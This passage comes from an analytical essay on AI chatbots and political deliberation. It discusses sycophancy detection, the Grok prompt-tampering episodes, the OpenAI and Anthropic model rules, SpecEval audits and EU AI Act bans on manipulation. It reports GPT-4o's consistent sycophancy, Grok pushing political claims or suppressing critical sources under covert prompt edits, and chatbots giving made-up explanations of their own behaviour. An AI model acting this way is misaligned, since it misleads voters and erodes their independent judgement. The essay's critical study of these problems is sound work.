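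These scores rate the texts, not their effect on readers, because the researchers didn't measure what readers learned or believed. The judge model didn't see the condition names, but it did see the system prompt and the user's exact request. Seeing a request for brief caveats may make it judge the answer more harshly. An independent panel that saw only the answers would provide better evidence.

Presenting opposing reasons can also create false balance. If the accounts show that the school can afford the specialist, the assistant shouldn't present this as one of two equally good opinions. But whether the town should spend the money on something else is a dispute about values, so the voter needs the best reasons on each side. Shah and colleagues also warn against defining cooperation as "bland both-sides language". If a resident asks for help with a speech in favour of the tax, the assistant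 should provide one, and the speech can still be honest about the opponents' main concern.

### Signalling accommodation

An assistant could also tell users when it is adjusting an answer to suit their opinions. A voter who knew that the chatbot had softened its answer after hearing their opinion could ask for the original. The idea is plausible, but no experiment described here has tested it.

Some evidence suggests that the information would be useful. Thirteen of the 48 people who used Ma and colleagues' discussion system weren't sure why or how the AI had changed its opinions. One wondered whether it had responded to the argument or was just programmed to give way. Detecting accommodation also seems feasible. Frantzi and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to classify GPT-4o's conversational behaviour, including sycophancy. On 19 test transcripts, Gemini's labels matched a human coder's 92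 percent of the time, averaged across all the features it coded. But these were finished conversations, and a live signal would have to work after each reply.

A simple warning light would be nearly useless for a model as consistently sycophantic as GPT-4o, because it would almost always be on. It would be more informative for the system to answer the question twice, first without access to the voter's opinion and then with it, and show what changed. The comparison might show, for example, that the second answer no longer mentioned the school's spare money. Asking the model to explain the change would be less reliable, since chatbots' explanations of their own behaviour can be made up.

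The comparison would also have to separate tone from substance. An assistant can be warm towards a nervous voter while giving the same facts it would give anyone else. If it flagged every kind word, people would soon ignore the flags and might miss the ones that marked a change in the facts it gave.

### Who writes the instructions

An operator can remove any of these features with a line in the system prompt. In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began raising claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa when replying to posts about unrelated subjects, including baseball, on the social media platform X. xAI said that someone had edited the prompt for Grok's replies without authorisation, directing the chatbot to give a specific response on a political topic. The company promised to publish its prompts, tighten its review of changes and monitor the replies around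 the clock.

By xAI's account, this was steering through deployment, because the change was to the prompt and not to the model. People noticed it within hours because the subject kept appearing where it didn't belong. An instruction to leave something out is much harder to notice. In February 2025, users had found an instruction in Grok's prompt to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI executive blamed an employee, saying they had added it without approval.

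Both episodes show that a single employee may be able to alter what a widely used assistant tells people about politics, and that a company's internal review may not catch it, though there is no evidence in either case that anyone's opinion changed. Publishing prompts helps outsiders detect changes like these to an assistant if the published version is the one in use, but it doesn't reveal what a model learned in training.

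### What OpenAI and Anthropic publish

Some developers publish rules for how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec. *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, published by OpenAI in February 2025, says that models should help users make their own decisions, which includes "avoiding steering users with an agenda" and "defaulting to objectivity". Operators and users can override most of the rules within limits set by OpenAI. The limits matter more when an operator has an agenda. In the October 2025 version of the *Model Spec*, OpenAI promises not to allow use of its models for "targeted or scaled exclusion, manipulation" or for "eroding participation in civic processes". *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger thezvi, lists a ban on helping with the targeted manipulation of political views among the rules that operators cannot override.

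Anthropic relies more on the model's judgement. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith write that the company generally prefers to cultivate good values, "at some expense of predictability, transparency, and evaluability". Anthropic doesn't want its model, Claude, to make deceptive statements or help others make them. It counts the loss of "human epistemic autonomy" as a serious harm to society, and lists rigging elections through "large-scale disinformation campaigns" as an illegitimate use of power. On contested political questions, it wants Claude to give balanced information and be reticent about its own opinions, but to avoid false balance. It also holds Claude to a higher standard for what Claude does unprompted than for what an operator or user requests.

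The two approaches would probably treat an announced Yes campaign chatbot alike, since both companies let operators change many defaults and neither objects to one-sided argument in itself. They differ more over the disguised voter guide. OpenAI's ban on targeted political manipulation applies more clearly to a chatbot instructed to play on one pensioner's fears than to a guide that gives everyone the same slanted facts. OpenAI would have to decide whether the guide counts as "scaled" manipulation. Anthropic's broader objection to deception applies to the guide more readily. But manipulating a local vote isn't among the seven things Claude must never do, whatever its instructions, so the outcome would depend on the model's judgement.

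Publishing rules also doesn't guarantee that models follow them. *SpecEval* (2025) audited 16 models and reported that GPT-4.1 scored an average of 79 percent on OpenAI's rules, but lower on avoiding political manipulation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 84 percent on an earlier version of Anthropic's constitution. Newer models have replaced both. For the main scores, each company's model judged its own answers, so the scores may miss faults that a model doesn't recognise.

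The rules also don't cover everything these companies sell. Askell and Carlsmith note that some of Anthropic's specialised models don't fully fit the constitution. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* describes a dispute in February 2026, when the US Department of Defense demanded unrestricted access to Claude and Anthropic refused to allow its use for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The constitution doesn't govern military deployments, so the limits in dispute were in a contract. Voters usually can't read an operator's contract, even when the company's constitution is public.

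Questions that involve a company's own interests are another test of the rules it gives its assistant. In an article covered by the University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, Shany asks how Claude's expected loyalty to Anthropic would affect its answers to researchers who criticise the company or users comparing it with competitors. Askell and Carlsmith partly answer this by writing that Claude shouldn't favour Anthropic's interests when deciding how to help people. Outsiders could check by asking Claude the same questions about Anthropic and a rival, changing only the names.

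### What European law prohibits

A company can change its own rules whenever it likes, but it can't change the law. Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has prohibited certain uses of AI since February 2025. Companies that violate it face fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Two of its prohibitions concern manipulation.

The first covers systems that use subliminal techniques, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". It applies if several further conditions are met:

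- The technique materially distorts people's behaviour, either by design or in effect.
- It does so by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- It leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made.
- This causes someone significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The second covers systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a particular social or economic situation. It too applies only when the system materially distorts behaviour and causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm.

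If the town were in the EU, the disguised voter guide would count as a deceptive technique under the Act and might impair voters' ability to make informed decisions. It would be harder to prove that the guide changed voters' decisions and caused significant harm. An experiment can show that a guide moves average opinion, but not which voters would have voted differently without it. The Act doesn't define significant harm, and a higher tax bill or a changed vote may not qualify.

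Article 5 therefore leaves out a lot of influence that could damage deliberation. It doesn't prohibit announced advocacy, flattery that makes people overconfident without causing serious harm, or changing a belief without affecting any decision. The word "purposefully" also makes it debatable whether the article covers unintended habits that a model picked up in training.

Other parts of the Act fill some of the gaps with duties instead of bans. Systems intended to influence elections, referendums or how people vote count as high-risk, so they must meet requirements such as risk management and human oversight. Providers must also ensure that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. Neither rule would stop a chatbot from calling every tax an "investment" or every tax a "burden".

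### Power over the words people use

Monti argues that choices of this kind can amount to domination even if no single answer deceives anyone. Monti starts from the philosopher Charles Taylor's idea that people evaluate their own desires, for example as generous or selfish. They do this in a language they share with others and keep revising as they talk. If a voter's neighbours call the school tax an investment, the voter can object that it feels like a burden, and the neighbours may come to see it differently.

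Chatbots now take part in many conversations without being open to revision in this way. Monti fears that they could cause what the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls value capture, in which an institution's simplified version of a value replaces someone's own richer or still developing one. For example, a student who came to university to understand history might end up caring only about grades. Monti thinks a chatbot could do this more subtly than an institution, because it can adapt its vocabulary to each person and doesn't need to simplify.

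Philip Pettit defines domination as the capacity to interfere arbitrarily in choices that someone else is in a position to make. On this view, a servant with a kind master is still dominated, because the master could interfere at any time. Similarly, a company that can change how its assistant describes taxes to millions of people, without answering to them, has power over them even if it never uses it. It could also filter out certain political opinions, and the public would have no say. Showing that all its answers are accurate would not rebut the charge of domination.

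The best reply is that this argument would also apply to newspapers, broadcasters and schoolbooks. They have always influenced how people talk about taxes, but most of them don't dominate anyone as long as people can hear other descriptions and the publishers face criticism, competition and the law. Domination, as Pettit defines it, requires arbitrary power, and such checks make power less arbitrary. A voter who dislikes one assistant's vocabulary can use another, or talk to the neighbours. If the values models express are as erratic as Monti reports, developers may also have less control over people's vocabulary than the argument supposes. A company doesn't gain power over people from behaviour it can't control, although Monti counts this erratic behaviour as another arbitrary element.

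I think the reply defeats the claim that domination follows simply from a few companies' ability to influence language, but it is less reassuring about the future. Switching assistants helps less if models from different companies share a slant, as they largely did when Tsirtsis and colleagues had them rewrite people's posts. Newspaper readers can also compare copies, whereas chatbot conversations are private and may differ between people. The small effect of eight weeks of covert persuasion doesn't settle the matter, because that experiment measured people's opinions about one policy, not the words in which they thought about it.

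Giving more people a say in an assistant's rules might also reduce the danger. OpenAI says in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that it doesn't want control of AI "concentrated in the hands of a few" and wants more people to help shape it. Publishing rules lets people criticise them, but the company still decides what they are. Delacroix wants communities to share in that decision, and points to Masakhane, a grassroots project on machine translation for African languages whose participants voted on meeting agendas and moved freely between roles. A town could try something similar on a small scale by commissioning its own voter guide, publishing the instructions and letting residents for and against the school tax propose changes to the wording.
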